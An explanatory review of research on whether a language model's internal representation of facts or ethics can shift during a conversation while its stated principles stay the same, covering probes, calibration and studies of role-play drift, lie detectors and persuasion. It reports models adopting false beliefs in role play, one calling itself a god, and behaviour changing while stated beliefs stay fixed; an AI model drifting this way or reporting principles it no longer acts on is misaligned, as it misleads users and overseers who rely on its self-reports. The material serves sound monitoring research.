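# Persona drift and representational shift in language models: can a concept change inside a model while its stated principles stay the same?

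## What does it mean for a concept to change inside a model while its stated principles stay the same?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. As it runs, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can use some of these numbers as a rough score for a concept, such as how factual a statement is or how ethical an action is. They can also estimate from the activations how close the model is to its default character, the helpful assistant its developers trained it to play. Both measurements can change during a conversation. Representational shift is a change in how the activations encode a concept, and persona drift is movement away from the assistant character. It is still an open question whether either can happen while the model keeps describing its principles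 the same way.

Suppose that at turn 1 a user asks a model about its principles, and it answers that it does not assert falsehoods. The user then asks whether opening the heart chakra (in some yogic traditions, a centre of spiritual energy in the chest) can close a wound. The model answers no, and its activations also represent the claim as non-factual. A long and increasingly mystical conversation follows. At turn 15 the user asks about its principles again, and the model repeats its earlier answer word for word, but its activations now represent the chakra claim as factual.

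No published study appears to show a concept changing inside a model while the model's stated principles stay the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They replayed conversations to a model, including one about chakras, and saw answers swap sides in its activations. But the model's answers about chakras changed too, and they did not track what it said about its principles. Other studies test other parts of the question. Most use open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) with 1 to 70 billion parameters, because outsiders can read activations only from a model they run themselves.

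The model in the invented case has not obviously lied. The rule "do not assert falsehoods" depends on the concept "false", so if that concept comes to cover different claims, the rule can permit different conduct without any change in its wording. Similarly, someone who promised never to eat meat, and who has since stopped counting fish as meat, could sincerely repeat the promise while eating cod.

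### From text to activations

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example "New Orleans is in", where a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". To write a reply, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

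Every token passes through the model's layers, a series of computations between the input and the prediction. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then processes the numbers for each token separately. So the numbers for a question at turn 15 can depend on all fourteen turns before it, even if the question repeats the one from turn 1 word for word.

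Those numbers are the activations. Each token has one list of them at each layer, with thousands of entries in a real model. Each list can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. The residual stream is the running sum of activations that each layer reads from and adds to. *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the representation that the model uses to choose the next token, which is why editing it changes the output. Most of the measurements that follow are taken from the residual stream.

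A direction is a line through this space along which a concept appears to vary. Researchers usually find one by recording activations for two contrasting sets of examples, such as true and false statements, averaging each set, and subtracting one average from the other. A probe is a simple classifier, or just such a direction, that researchers fit on labelled examples to score the concept. It is separate from the model and takes the model's activations as input, not the text. Herrmann and Levinstein compare using a probe to working out from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim.

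Projection turns an activation into a score that measures how far the activation lies along the direction. The score is the dot product, calculated by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose activations had two entries instead of thousands, and the factual direction was (0.6, 0.8). A claim with the activation (−3, 1) would score −3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = −1, which is on the non-factual side if zero is the dividing line. If the same claim had the activation (2, 1) fourteen turns later, it would score 2 and have crossed to the factual side.

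In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of the direction the probe found to the residual stream while the model runs, then checks whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the probe may have picked up a pattern that the model doesn't use.

A self-report is the text a model produces when someone asks about its own principles, traits or states. It counts as introspection only if the internal state it describes helped to cause it. A persona is the character a model is playing. According to Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, early training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training makes one of them, the Assistant, the central character.

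A persona can also be measured in a model's activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, prompted three models to answer questions in 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and recorded the activations. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the default assistant to get a direction. Projecting the model's activations onto this direction gives a rough measure of how assistant-like the model is at a given turn.

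### Four things that "drift" can mean

Researchers write about drift in at least four things: a model's stated principles, its behavior, its representation of a particular concept, and the persona it is playing. They rarely specify which of these their papers leave out.

Drift most often refers to a change in a model's behaviour. Two 2026 papers define it this way, without reference to activations. *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* defines "ethical drift" as a progressive change in behaviour as prompts add one source of stress after another. *Model vs. User* tracks "conversational drift" in how strongly a model's replies express a value, and reports that this strength often changed between the first and last turns even when nobody had steered the model.

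*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) uses "drift" in a narrower sense that is close to the chakra case. At each turn, a model updates a ledger of the user's constraints, such as those for a schedule, and proposes an answer. A turn counts as drift when the ledger is still consistent but the answer violates a constraint in it, so a checker that looks only at the ledger does not detect the problem. The definition does not cover what happens inside the model.

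"Drift" can also refer to a change inside the model. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), a paper on false memories in AI agents, uses "concept drift" for movement in the model's hidden states, or activations. Lu and colleagues connect the two senses, using "persona drift" for a slide into harmful or bizarre behaviour that is out of character for the assistant and predicting it from the position of the activations along their axis.

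Persona drift and representational shift may well be connected. Lampinen and colleagues think the swaps they saw are consistent with a model playing a role, in which case a change of persona would also change the concept. But this hypothesis still has to be tested, and the two might occur separately. For example, a model that has read forty pages of a client's mistaken account of a contract could come to represent the account as factual while its tone and activations remain those of an ordinary assistant.

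If conduct and persona are set aside for a moment, report and representation leave four combinations. In the chakra case they would look like this:

| Stated principle | Representation of the claim | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The model gives the same principle at turns 1 and 15, and the probe places the chakra claim on the non-factual side both times. |
| Unchanged | Changed | The model repeats its principle, but the claim has crossed to the factual side. |
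| Changed | Unchanged | Under pressure from the user, the model answers that truth is whatever feels true. The probe still places the claim on the non-factual side. |
| Changed | Changed | The model announces that it now speaks as a healer with a truth of its own, and the claim has crossed over as well. |

An observer who reads only the answers about principles cannot tell the top two rows of the table apart. Asking the model directly about the chakra claim would help if its answer changes with the representation, as answers broadly did for Lampinen and colleagues. The shift is harder to detect if the direct answer also stays the same and only the activations change. The table also simplifies real data, in which a probe score can shift only partway.

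### Change in the context and change in the weights

Everything in the chakra case can happen without any change to the model's weights, the parameters that training sets. A conversation only adds to the context, the text that the model takes as input. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, each new conversation begins with the model in the same state and with no memory of earlier prompts. A shift that comes from the context alone therefore disappears when the user opens a new chat, and a researcher can reproduce it by feeding in the same text. This is why Lampinen and colleagues could replay conversations that their model had never taken part in.

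Further training does change the weights, so it can change the activations in every later conversation. If the chakra claim falls on the factual side at turn 1 of an empty chat, the conversation cannot have caused it. Starting a new chat won't undo the change; the developer has to train the model again or restore the older weights. The change is also harder to measure, because a direction fitted to the old weights may no longer pick out the same concept in the new ones. Researchers can keep the old direction or fit a new one, and the two can give different estimates of how much has changed.

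Steering changes a model's activations without changing its weights or the text, and the change lasts for as long as the researcher keeps adding a direction to the activations. Steering is a good way to test what a direction does, but a shift produced this way is not evidence that an ordinary conversation would produce it.

### What evidence of a dissociation requires

A dissociation occurs when two measures that should agree change separately. To show one between a model's stated principles and its internal representations, a researcher needs to measure both at the same points in the same conversation. One study in which stated principles hold steady and another in which activations shift do not together show a dissociation, because the principles might also have changed in the second study, which did not measure them.

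Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, used a design that suits this question, although they studied moods (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) rather than principles. At each of ten turns, they took a probe score over the model's reply and then asked the model to rate the same state from 0 to 9. They left the question and rating out of the continuing conversation so that asking at one turn could not affect the next.

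Even so, "the same point" was hard to define. The rating question moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same position after the user's real next message. A question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far, so a probe reading taken after the rating question is a poor guide to the state the question was meant to measure.

Each measure also needs evidence that it measures what it is named for. Martorell and Bianchi offer two kinds for their probes. First, they steered models along a probe's direction, and a separate judge model identified which of two replies had been pushed towards the happier or more focused end with 63% to 97% accuracy, depending on the model and the mood. Second, they told a model to respond in, say, the happiest way possible, then deleted that instruction and scored the reply. The reply scored higher than one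 written under the opposite instruction in all 32 pairings of model and mood.

Without checks of this kind, a label can mislead badly. Mittal and colleagues built directions for separate workplace values by contrasting replies that followed all the values relevant to a scenario with replies that violated them. The directions for integrity, compliance and accountability were nearly identical, with cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.94 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), so a probe labeled "integrity" would have measured something like general obedience. When they rebuilt the examples so that the prompts differed in one value at a time, the similarities fell to between 0.09 and 0.45.

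A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish internal states that merely carry information from those that hold it in a usable format and those that affect what the system does. A person's heart rate carries information about excitement, but few people would call it a representation in any richer sense. A successful probe shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but finding out whether it has any effect requires an intervention such as steering. Some philosophers make use part of the definition of representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion from Harding under which activations represent a property only if the system uses the information to perform its task.

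The self-report is also hard to interpret. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists three explanations for a gap between what a model reports and how it behaves. The report and the behaviour may depend on different internal representations. They may share one that the model reads out differently in each setting. Or the gap may be an artefact, because the questionnaire and the task never put the model into comparable states. The third explanation could also apply to stated principles. "What are your principles?" and "Can a chakra close a wound?" are different prompts, so we should expect some difference in activations between them regardless of the earlier conversation.

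"Belief" and "value" are convenient words here, and both can be given working definitions that don't require the model to experience anything. For Herrmann and Levinstein, a representation is belief-like to the degree that it is accurate on questions the model should get right, stays consistent when a sentence is rephrased or negated, works the same way across subjects, and guides the output. The chakra case is hard to judge by this standard. If a direction gives correct results on general science but reversed results on chakras, the model's belief about chakras may have changed, or the direction may have stopped tracking belief on that subject. The definition of "value" can be even less demanding. Mittal and colleagues count how often a judge model finds that replies comply with a list of 21 organisational values.

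## How is a change in a representation measured from turn to turn?

In the chakra case, a claim crosses from the non-factual to the factual side of a direction between turns 1 and 15. To detect this, a researcher has to fit the direction, decide where in the model to read it, and score the same claims at every turn. Choices at each step can change the result.

### Fitting a direction

Researchers first build examples that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write yes/no questions, then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true, and they removed the ambiguous ones by hand. Without this balancing, most of the factual answers might have been "yes", and a probe could have done well just by detecting that word. They then gave each question to the model under study twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", so each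 question supplied one factual and one non-factual example.

Some of their questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and should have the same answer whatever the conversation has been about. Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. They fitted the direction only on generic questions, so the topic of the conversation did not affect what counted as factual.

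There is no set of correct answers for mood, so Martorell and Bianchi used instructions to create the contrast. For wellbeing, they instructed each model to be happy in one system prompt (instructions placed ahead of a conversation) and sad in another, and had it answer 20 neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is, under each prompt. They then averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply.

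The simplest way to get a direction from such examples is a difference of means, which subtracts the average of the sad replies from the average of the happy ones. If the happy replies averaged (3, 5) and the sad ones (1, 5), the direction would be (2, 0), and only the first entry would count towards the score. When an entry varies a lot for unrelated reasons, a chance difference in it can outweigh the real differences in other entries. In Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, a single entry accounts for a large share of the variance, so Martorell and Bianchi divided each entry of the difference by that entry's variance within the happy and sad groups. Without this correction, the separation between the two moods collapsed or reversed over ranges of layers.

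Lampinen and colleagues used logistic regression instead. This method fits a weight for every entry, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum, called a logit, predicts the labels as well as possible. A logit of 0 means even odds that an answer is factual, and a logit of 2 means odds of about 7 to 1. Logistic regression can give noisy entries little weight, but with thousands of entries it can also fit chance patterns in a small sample. They reduced this risk by penalising large weights, and they held back 10% of the questions to test the result. They also trained on examples in which the user had asked for opposite answers, so that the direction would depend less on which answer the model was about to give.

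### Choosing a layer and a token

The same method gives a different direction at every layer, and some separate the two ends of a concept much better than others. Martorell and Bianchi chose among them with 40 short texts that they had not used for fitting, half expressing one end of a mood and half the other. For each layer they computed Cohen's d, the gap between the average scores of the two groups divided by the typical spread within a group. In the largest Gemma model, which has 62 layers, the best direction for wellbeing reached 6.29 and the best for focus only 1.54. As they note, these values are biased upward because they used the same texts to choose the layer.

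A truth probe fitted to one kind of text can fail on another, depending on the layer. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fitted a probe to plain statements and then applied it to statements inside a chat. At layer 56 of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, the probe still ranked a random true statement above a random false one 92% of the time, but at layers 24 to 30 it did no better than chance. Lampinen and colleagues guarded against this by picking a layer where their probe classified held-out generic questions well both in an empty chat and within the conversations they studied. They also repeated the analysis at other layers of their 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Factuality became detectable at around layer 24 to 26, and the results were fairly similar from there on.

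The next choice is which token's representation to measure. Lampinen and colleagues measured the "Yes" or "No" token as the model processed it as input. This let them compare both answers to every question, including answers the model would never have given. The drawback is that the measurement comes after the answer, so it can't show what led the model to choose it.

Martorell and Bianchi averaged the score over every token of a reply for their main measurement. An average depends less on any single word, but it reflects both what the reply was about and any lasting state. A cheerful reply to good news may score high on wellbeing just because of its content, and they acknowledge that their probes could be measuring expressed emotion.

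Researchers also take a reading at the token that opens the next reply, after the model has processed the user's message but before it has written anything. This reading can't reflect the reply's wording, but it can depend heavily on the user's latest message. It is also noisy. Scores at the start of consecutive replies had a median correlation of only 0.50, so a difference between two turns of one conversation is weak evidence of a trend. Martorell and Bianchi estimated change across all ten turns of 100 conversations per model.

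### Running the conversation

Researchers can replay an existing transcript to a model as if the model had written the assistant's side. Lampinen and colleagues took most of their transcripts from earlier research or from another language model, and changed the assistant's name to match the model under test. Replay lets researchers give two models exactly the same conversation and test conversations that a model would rarely produce. But a model's activations might change less, or differently, when it writes its own replies.

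To check this, Lampinen and colleagues had the model write its own replies in one of their conversations, a discussion about AI consciousness. They reused the user's messages, changing them only where the new replies made it necessary. The representations changed in much the same way, which is reassuring about using replayed conversations, although they tested only one.

Martorell and Bianchi had each model write its own replies from the start, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. They saved the conversations and fed them back through the models to take measurements. In principle this reproduces the original activations, but they measured compressed copies of the models that stored each weight in 4 bits, so the activations may have differed slightly from those behind the original replies.

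To score a claim about chakras at turn 5, a researcher usually has to add a question that was never part of the conversation. The researcher can do this on a branch, as Martorell and Bianchi did for their mood ratings, by copying the conversation up to the end of turn 5, adding the question, recording the activations and then deleting the copy.

If the question stayed in the context, turn 15 would follow fourteen rounds of questions about chakras. Those questions, rather than the conversation itself, could then cause a shift. The model could also copy its earlier answers, which would make it look more stable than it is.

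Branching also lets researchers ask many questions at the same point in a conversation. Martorell and Bianchi asked each model 18 rating questions at every turn, each on a separate branch, so that no answer could influence another. Branching keeps a question from affecting the rest of the conversation, but the question can still shift a measurement of the representation taken after it on the same branch.

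### Turning scores into a measure of change

At each turn, a researcher now has two scores for every question, one for the factual answer and one for the non-factual answer. Lampinen and colleagues combine them into a margin:

margin = sum over all questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

They call the empty chat turn 0 and use it as the baseline. The questions and scores below are invented:

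| Question | Factual answer | Turn 0: factual − non-factual | Turn 15: factual − non-factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can opening the heart chakra close a wound? | No | 3 − (−2) = 5 | −2 − 2 = −4 |
| Can a voltmeter measure chakra energy? | No | 2 − (−2) = 4 | −1 − 2 = −3 |
| Is the heart chakra missing from chest X-rays? | Yes | 1 − (−2) = 3 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Margin | | 12 | −6 |

The margin has fallen from 12 to −6, so by turn 15 the probe scores the non-factual answers higher overall. The factual answer to the X-ray question still scores higher than the non-factual one, but the total doesn't show this.

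The subtraction removes any shift that affects both answers equally. If a conversation lowered all six scores by 1, the margin would stay the same. This is useful because in the consciousness conversation, Lampinen and colleagues saw that factual and non-factual answers both moved somewhat towards the non-factual side, in addition to the reversal between them. A simple average of the scores would have mixed the two effects.

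The size of a margin is hard to interpret on its own because it grows with the number of questions and depends on the scale of the probe. A margin of −6 from one probe could represent a larger change than −20 from another.

Sturgeon and colleagues deal with the problem of scale by calibrating their scores against statements that are known to be true or false. If s is the probe's score for a claim, then:

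calibrated score = (s − mean score of false statements) / (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements)

After calibration, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true statement scores 1. If the raw means are −2 for false statements and 4 for true ones, they are 6 points apart, and a claim with a raw score of −1.7 has a calibrated score of 0.3 / 6 = 0.05. If its raw score later rises to −1.4, its calibrated score becomes 0.6 / 6 = 0.10. The difference between the two calibrated scores, 0.05, is called the lift. The claim has moved toward the true statements by a twentieth of the distance between the two means.

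Sturgeon and colleagues found an average lift of about 0.05 after training Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical characters such as Charles Darwin. The claims were falsehoods that the character would have believed, for example that a luminiferous aether carries light. A lift of this size can be a real effect and still leave a claim clearly classed as false.

A lift can also appear when a claim's own score hasn't changed. If the claim stays at −1.7 and the mean for true statements falls from 4 to 1, with everything else the same, the calibrated score becomes 0.3 / 3 = 0.10, again a lift of 0.05. The model now separates true statements from false ones less sharply. Reporting the two means alongside the lift would show whether it came from a change in the claim's score or in the means.

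### When the direction itself rotates

A claim's score can change because its activation moves along a fixed direction, as in the cases above. It can also change because the direction that best separates the concept rotates, which happens when the labelled examples move relative to one another. The score can then change even if the claim's own activation hasn't moved.

Suppose a claim has the activation (1, 2) and the factual direction, which best separates factual from non-factual examples, is (1, 0). The claim's score is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1. Later, the factual direction is (0.58, 0.81). Both directions have a length of 1, so their cosine similarity is their dot product, 0.58, which corresponds to an angle of about 55 degrees. The claim's activation is still (1, 2), but its score is now 1 × 0.58 + 2 × 0.81 = 2.2. If the direction had stayed at (1, 0) and the activation had moved to (2.2, 2),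 the score would also have been 2.2, so we can't tell from the score alone whether the direction or the activation changed.

Sturgeon and colleagues compared truth directions in Llama 3.3 70B before and after they trained it on a narrow set of harmful examples. This training produced emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour that spreads well beyond the examples. At layer 56, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions was about 0.58.

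Researchers can keep the old direction (a frozen probe) to measure how far a claim has moved along it. They can also fit a new direction to activations recorded after the change (a refitted probe) to measure where the claim now lies relative to truths and falsehoods as the changed model represents them.

Martorell and Bianchi froze their probes for the length of a conversation, as did Lampinen and colleagues. Sturgeon and colleagues froze theirs when they changed only the prompt, but refitted it after training that changed the weights. They also tried the frozen probe on the misaligned models and got equal or larger lifts, so the result didn't depend on refitting.

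Raw scores from a frozen probe and a refitted one are not comparable, even when the probes' directions are close. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this on 30 characters by scoring 14,400 statements with each combination of model (original or trained) and probe (original or refitted). The average score was −0.89 for the original model with the original probe. Training the model alone lowered it to −1.24, and refitting the probe alone lowered it to −1.32. Changing the probe moved the average more than training the model did, although the cosine similarity between the probes was about 0.97. For the Darwin model, the two probes still ranked the statements in almost the same order, so most of the difference was a change of scale or offset, which calibration is meant to remove.

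In other cases the two kinds of probe give different results. Sturgeon and colleagues also used Open Character Training, a more intensive method that trains a model on a written account of a character's outlook and then on self-descriptions in that character's voice. With refitted probes, modern truths rejected in the character's era moved away from the true side. The frozen probe did not confirm this, and the cosine between the two probes' directions averaged only 0.40. But the trained models also denied modern truths more often in conversation, which is some reason to trust the refitted probes here.

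Refitting the probe within a conversation carries a different risk, because it can hide the change being measured. Suppose the chakra claims have flipped by turn 15, and a researcher refits the probe on chakra questions using the real-world answers as labels. The regression will fit the reversed direction, so the factual answers will score as factual again. The only trace of the flip will be a cosine close to −1 between the old and new directions. It is safer to refit on generic questions asked at turn 15 and then score the chakra claims with that probe. Either kind of probe may no longer measure factuality so late in a conversation.

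Directions also rotate from one layer to the next, so a researcher must read the same layer at every turn. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) told models either to answer truthfully or to lie about simple facts, and computed a factuality direction for each condition at every layer. The two directions were roughly parallel once true and false statements had separated into clusters, became perpendicular in the middle layers, and were nearly opposite by the later layers. This rotation happened within a single pass through the model, without any conversation.

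Yang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it to suit the instruction. They found the same pattern when they told models to agree with a user's false opinion, and also for a left–right direction when a model had to describe a scene from another person's viewpoint. When a model got an answer wrong because it didn't know the fact, true and false statements separated less cleanly and a single direction no longer described the difference well. When they copied activations from lying runs into honest ones at a handful of attention heads, both the answers and the directions shifted towards those of the lying runs. They take this as evidence that the two shifts have a common cause, but don't claim that the rotation produces the lie.

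The same model can therefore give opposite scores at different layers at the same point in a conversation. A researcher who read turn 1 at an early layer and turn 15 at a late one could mistake a difference between layers for a change over time. Choosing the layer with the largest shift at each turn would have a similar effect. The amount of rotation can also depend on the layer. For models trained to speak as historical characters, Sturgeon and colleagues report a cosine with the original truth direction of about 0.97 at layer 30, but an average of 0.82 in a separate analysis at layer 56.

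### Measures that use only text

Many studies of drift never look at activations. Luo and Laban (2026) use a typical method in *SPASM*, a system for generating conversations between two language models, one of which plays a client with an assigned persona. They ask the client about its concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation, then repeat the questions as the conversation goes on and compare the answers.

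To compare them, they use an embedding model, a separate program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Drift at turn t is then:

drift = 1 − cosine similarity between the embeddings of the first answer and the answer at turn t

If the cosine is 0.9, drift is 0.1. The method takes little compute and works on any model that can answer a question, including GPT-4o-mini, whose weights are not public. It can also detect changes that nobody thought to build a probe for. Luo and Laban used it to test a new way of labelling the conversation history, which marks each message as the model's own or its partner's. The largest improvement was in GPT-4o-mini's answers about emotions, where average drift fell by 0.042.

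Luo and Laban describe their questions as eliciting the model's "internal representation of the persona", but the score depends only on the wording of the answers. The embeddings come from a different model and don't directly measure the activations of the one that answered. An embedding distance also shows how large a change is, but not its direction. A harmless rephrasing can raise the distance, while adding a single "not" that reverses the meaning may raise it very little.

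A text measure can't detect a change that doesn't alter the text, which is a bigger limitation for this question. In the chakra case, the two statements of principle have identical embeddings, so the measured drift is 0 even if the margin on the chakra questions has fallen from 12 to −6.

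## Do representations of facts and ethics change during a conversation?

A model's representation of facts can reverse during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, showed this mainly in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. After a long conversation about chakras, the model's activations represented false answers about chakras as factual and true ones as non-factual. Its representations of answers to generic questions changed little. The evidence that representations of ethics change is much more limited, because it comes from one short prompt in which the user asks for wrong answers.

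### Opposite day

In that prompt, a user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The assistant plays along and replies that it is not opposite day. In the next two exchanges, it claims that the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica and that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. Lampinen and colleagues wrote these exchanges by hand, gave them to the model, and then scored generic questions about facts and about ethics.

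After a few turns of opposite day, the model's scores flipped along the factuality and ethics directions that had been fitted in an empty chat. Factual answers scored as non-factual, and ethical ones as unethical. The model also gave wrong answers to most of the factual questions, as the user had asked, and its accuracy fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

Three exchanges probably didn't change what the model learned about the sun. A simpler explanation is that the direction never tracked truth alone. In an empty chat, the true answer is usually also the one the model is about to give and the one the user wants, so a direction fitted there could be tracking any of these. On opposite day, the user doesn't want the true answer.

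Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data, labelled by what is actually true, to get a more robust factuality direction. Answering "yes" to "Is the Earth larger than the sun?" is non-factual both in an empty chat and on opposite day, but the model would be expected to give that answer only on opposite day.

Later work supports this choice of training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes for truth or deception. In one test, they gave Llama 3.3 70B a sum such as 7 + 6 with an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. They then compared probe scores for "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. A probe trained on plain true and false statements ranked true answers above false ones only about 10% of the time, because it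 was mostly detecting whether the answer followed the instruction.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a similar probe on data that added one more topic and questions for which a system prompt demanded the wrong answer. The new probe ranked the true answers higher every time, which is not surprising, since they designed the training data to remove this confusion. But it also did better on role play. When true and false answers both followed an instruction to play a character such as a flat-earther, it ranked the true ones higher 98% of the time, compared with 89% for the older probe.

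### Consciousness and chakras

The more robust direction still flipped in the two longer conversations that Lampinen and colleagues tested. One was part of a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. The other was a role play in which the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The chakra transcript is useful because its questions have clearer answers than ones like "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks).

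In both conversations, the factuality margin (the total by which factual answers outscore non-factual ones) stayed roughly the same for generic questions but fell below zero for questions about the conversation's topic. The simpler direction, fitted without opposite day, gave similar results.

The model's answers changed too. These are the percentages of questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly:

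| Questions | Empty chat | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

On chakras, the model consistently gave the answers that suited the role play. Confusion can't explain its 0% accuracy, because guessing would have got about half of the yes/no questions right. The change was less complete on consciousness, where the model still gave the factual answer to more than a third of the questions.

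The effect also extended beyond the immediate topic. Accuracy on questions about the model's identity fell from 90.0% to 63.3% after the chakras conversation, but only to 86.7% after the conversation about consciousness. This may be because the assistant took on a new identity, as a god, in the chakras conversation but remained a language model in the one about consciousness.

This study shows that representations can change during a conversation, but the answers changed with them, so it doesn't show that representations can change while reports stay fixed. Lampinen and colleagues also report accuracy for each conversation as a whole rather than for each turn, so their figures would not show whether the representations crossed over some turns before or after the answers did.

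These results are in some tension with the role-play tests by von Klinski and colleagues. Both groups trained a direction on questions with demands for wrong answers. The direction in these results flipped after a long conversation, while the one in the role-play tests still mostly matched the default assistant's view of the facts when the model was given a one-line description of a character. Length may explain the difference, but the two groups also took readings at different tokens and trained on different questions. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single-turn chats and left drift over longer ones to future work.

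### The role the assistant plays

The changes can happen quickly. Lampinen and colleagues replayed a scripted argument in which two copies of a language model disagree about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the factuality scores for questions about consciousness swung back and forth, depending on which side the model was playing. A researcher who measured only after one side's messages would have seen a large, steady shift and missed that it reversed with every reply.

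They also tried to undo the shift in the chakras conversation by adding one exchange. In it, the user says the model has been under evaluation and asks it to report anything problematic in its earlier replies, and the scripted assistant criticises those replies and gives examples. This moved the chakra answers a long way back towards the correct side, but the margin did not fully recover. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions also shrank, though the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

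If one request for self-criticism can move the scores this far, a question about the model's principles might also move them and make the model look more stable than it was before the question. Lampinen and colleagues can't rule out that their questions had some effect of this kind.

Transcripts in which the assistant writes a science-fiction story at a user's request had a much weaker effect than the conversations. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the scores for related questions. A story about a conscious language model with the same name as the model under test changed them somewhat more. So false claims in the context do not seem to be enough on their own to cause the changes seen in the conversations.

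Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models adapt more when the assistant itself has taken on a role than when the pretence is explicit. They found a similar result when the model wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, which fits this explanation. However, they tested only two stories, and these differed from the conversations in topic and format as well as in being openly fictional, so the weaker adaptation may not be due to the explicit pretence alone.

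Other kinds of narrative may have more influence. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) reports that prolonged exposure to negative narratives made several mainstream models less accurate on tests of moral decision-making. It focuses on the emotionally charged stories and social conflicts that users bring to a chatbot, which look less like fiction. It measures behaviour, so its results don't conflict with the small shifts in activations that Lampinen and colleagues saw after science fiction.

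The scores also flipped by the end of both conversations in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, though somewhat less strongly than in the 27-billion one. The 4-billion version showed little reliable change. Larger models may adapt their representations more, or the smallest one may be worse at following a long context. Lampinen and colleagues could not fully separate these explanations.

The only model tested from another family was Alibaba's Qwen3 14B. In the opposite day test, its factuality and ethics scores flipped as Gemma's had, but with more noise. In an empty chat, it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly, which is close to chance, so there was no reliable baseline for measuring change. The evidence from longer conversations therefore comes from a single model family.

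### Stated beliefs also change

Since the model's answers changed in the chakras conversation, its answers to moral questions may also change. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested this in six models, including some of that year's leading commercial models. They asked each model a question, had it debate, read or do research, and then asked the same question again.

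In the debates, two models took opposite sides on 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, and tried to convince each other. The dilemmas drew on 39 moral principles from *Justice* by the philosopher Michael Sandel. In a separate persuasion condition, only one model tried to persuade the other, over ten rounds. In the reading condition, models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control.

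Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour, by giving models tasks in which a choice of tool implied a position. For example, booking a vegan restaurant would suggest support for veganism. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which position the actions reflected. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the stated belief or the behaviour changed:

| Model | Stated belief, after debate | Behaviour, after debate | Stated belief, after reading | Behaviour, after reading |
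|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |

One-sided persuasion changed GPT-5's stated beliefs even more. When the other model relied on relevant facts, GPT-5 changed its stated belief in 72.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 27.2%. Claude's rate was lower partly because it often refused the safety requests, and so tended to persuade the other model that they might be harmful.

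These percentages probably overstate how easily a model's firmest commitments change. Geng and colleagues chose safety requests that one model accepted and another refused, and models also disagree on many of their moral questions. Their main results don't include a comparison with simply asking the same question twice, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between answers. A position on a dilemma is also more specific than a principle, so a model could change its answer about whether a particular lie is justified without changing its stated principle that honesty matters.

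The gap between statements and actions is still relevant here. In debates, Claude 4 Sonnet's behaviour changed in 40.0% of cases but its stated belief in only 24.9%. If both figures cover the same cases, its behaviour changed while its stated belief stayed the same in at least 15% of them. The published totals don't identify those cases, and errors by the judge model could produce the same pattern.

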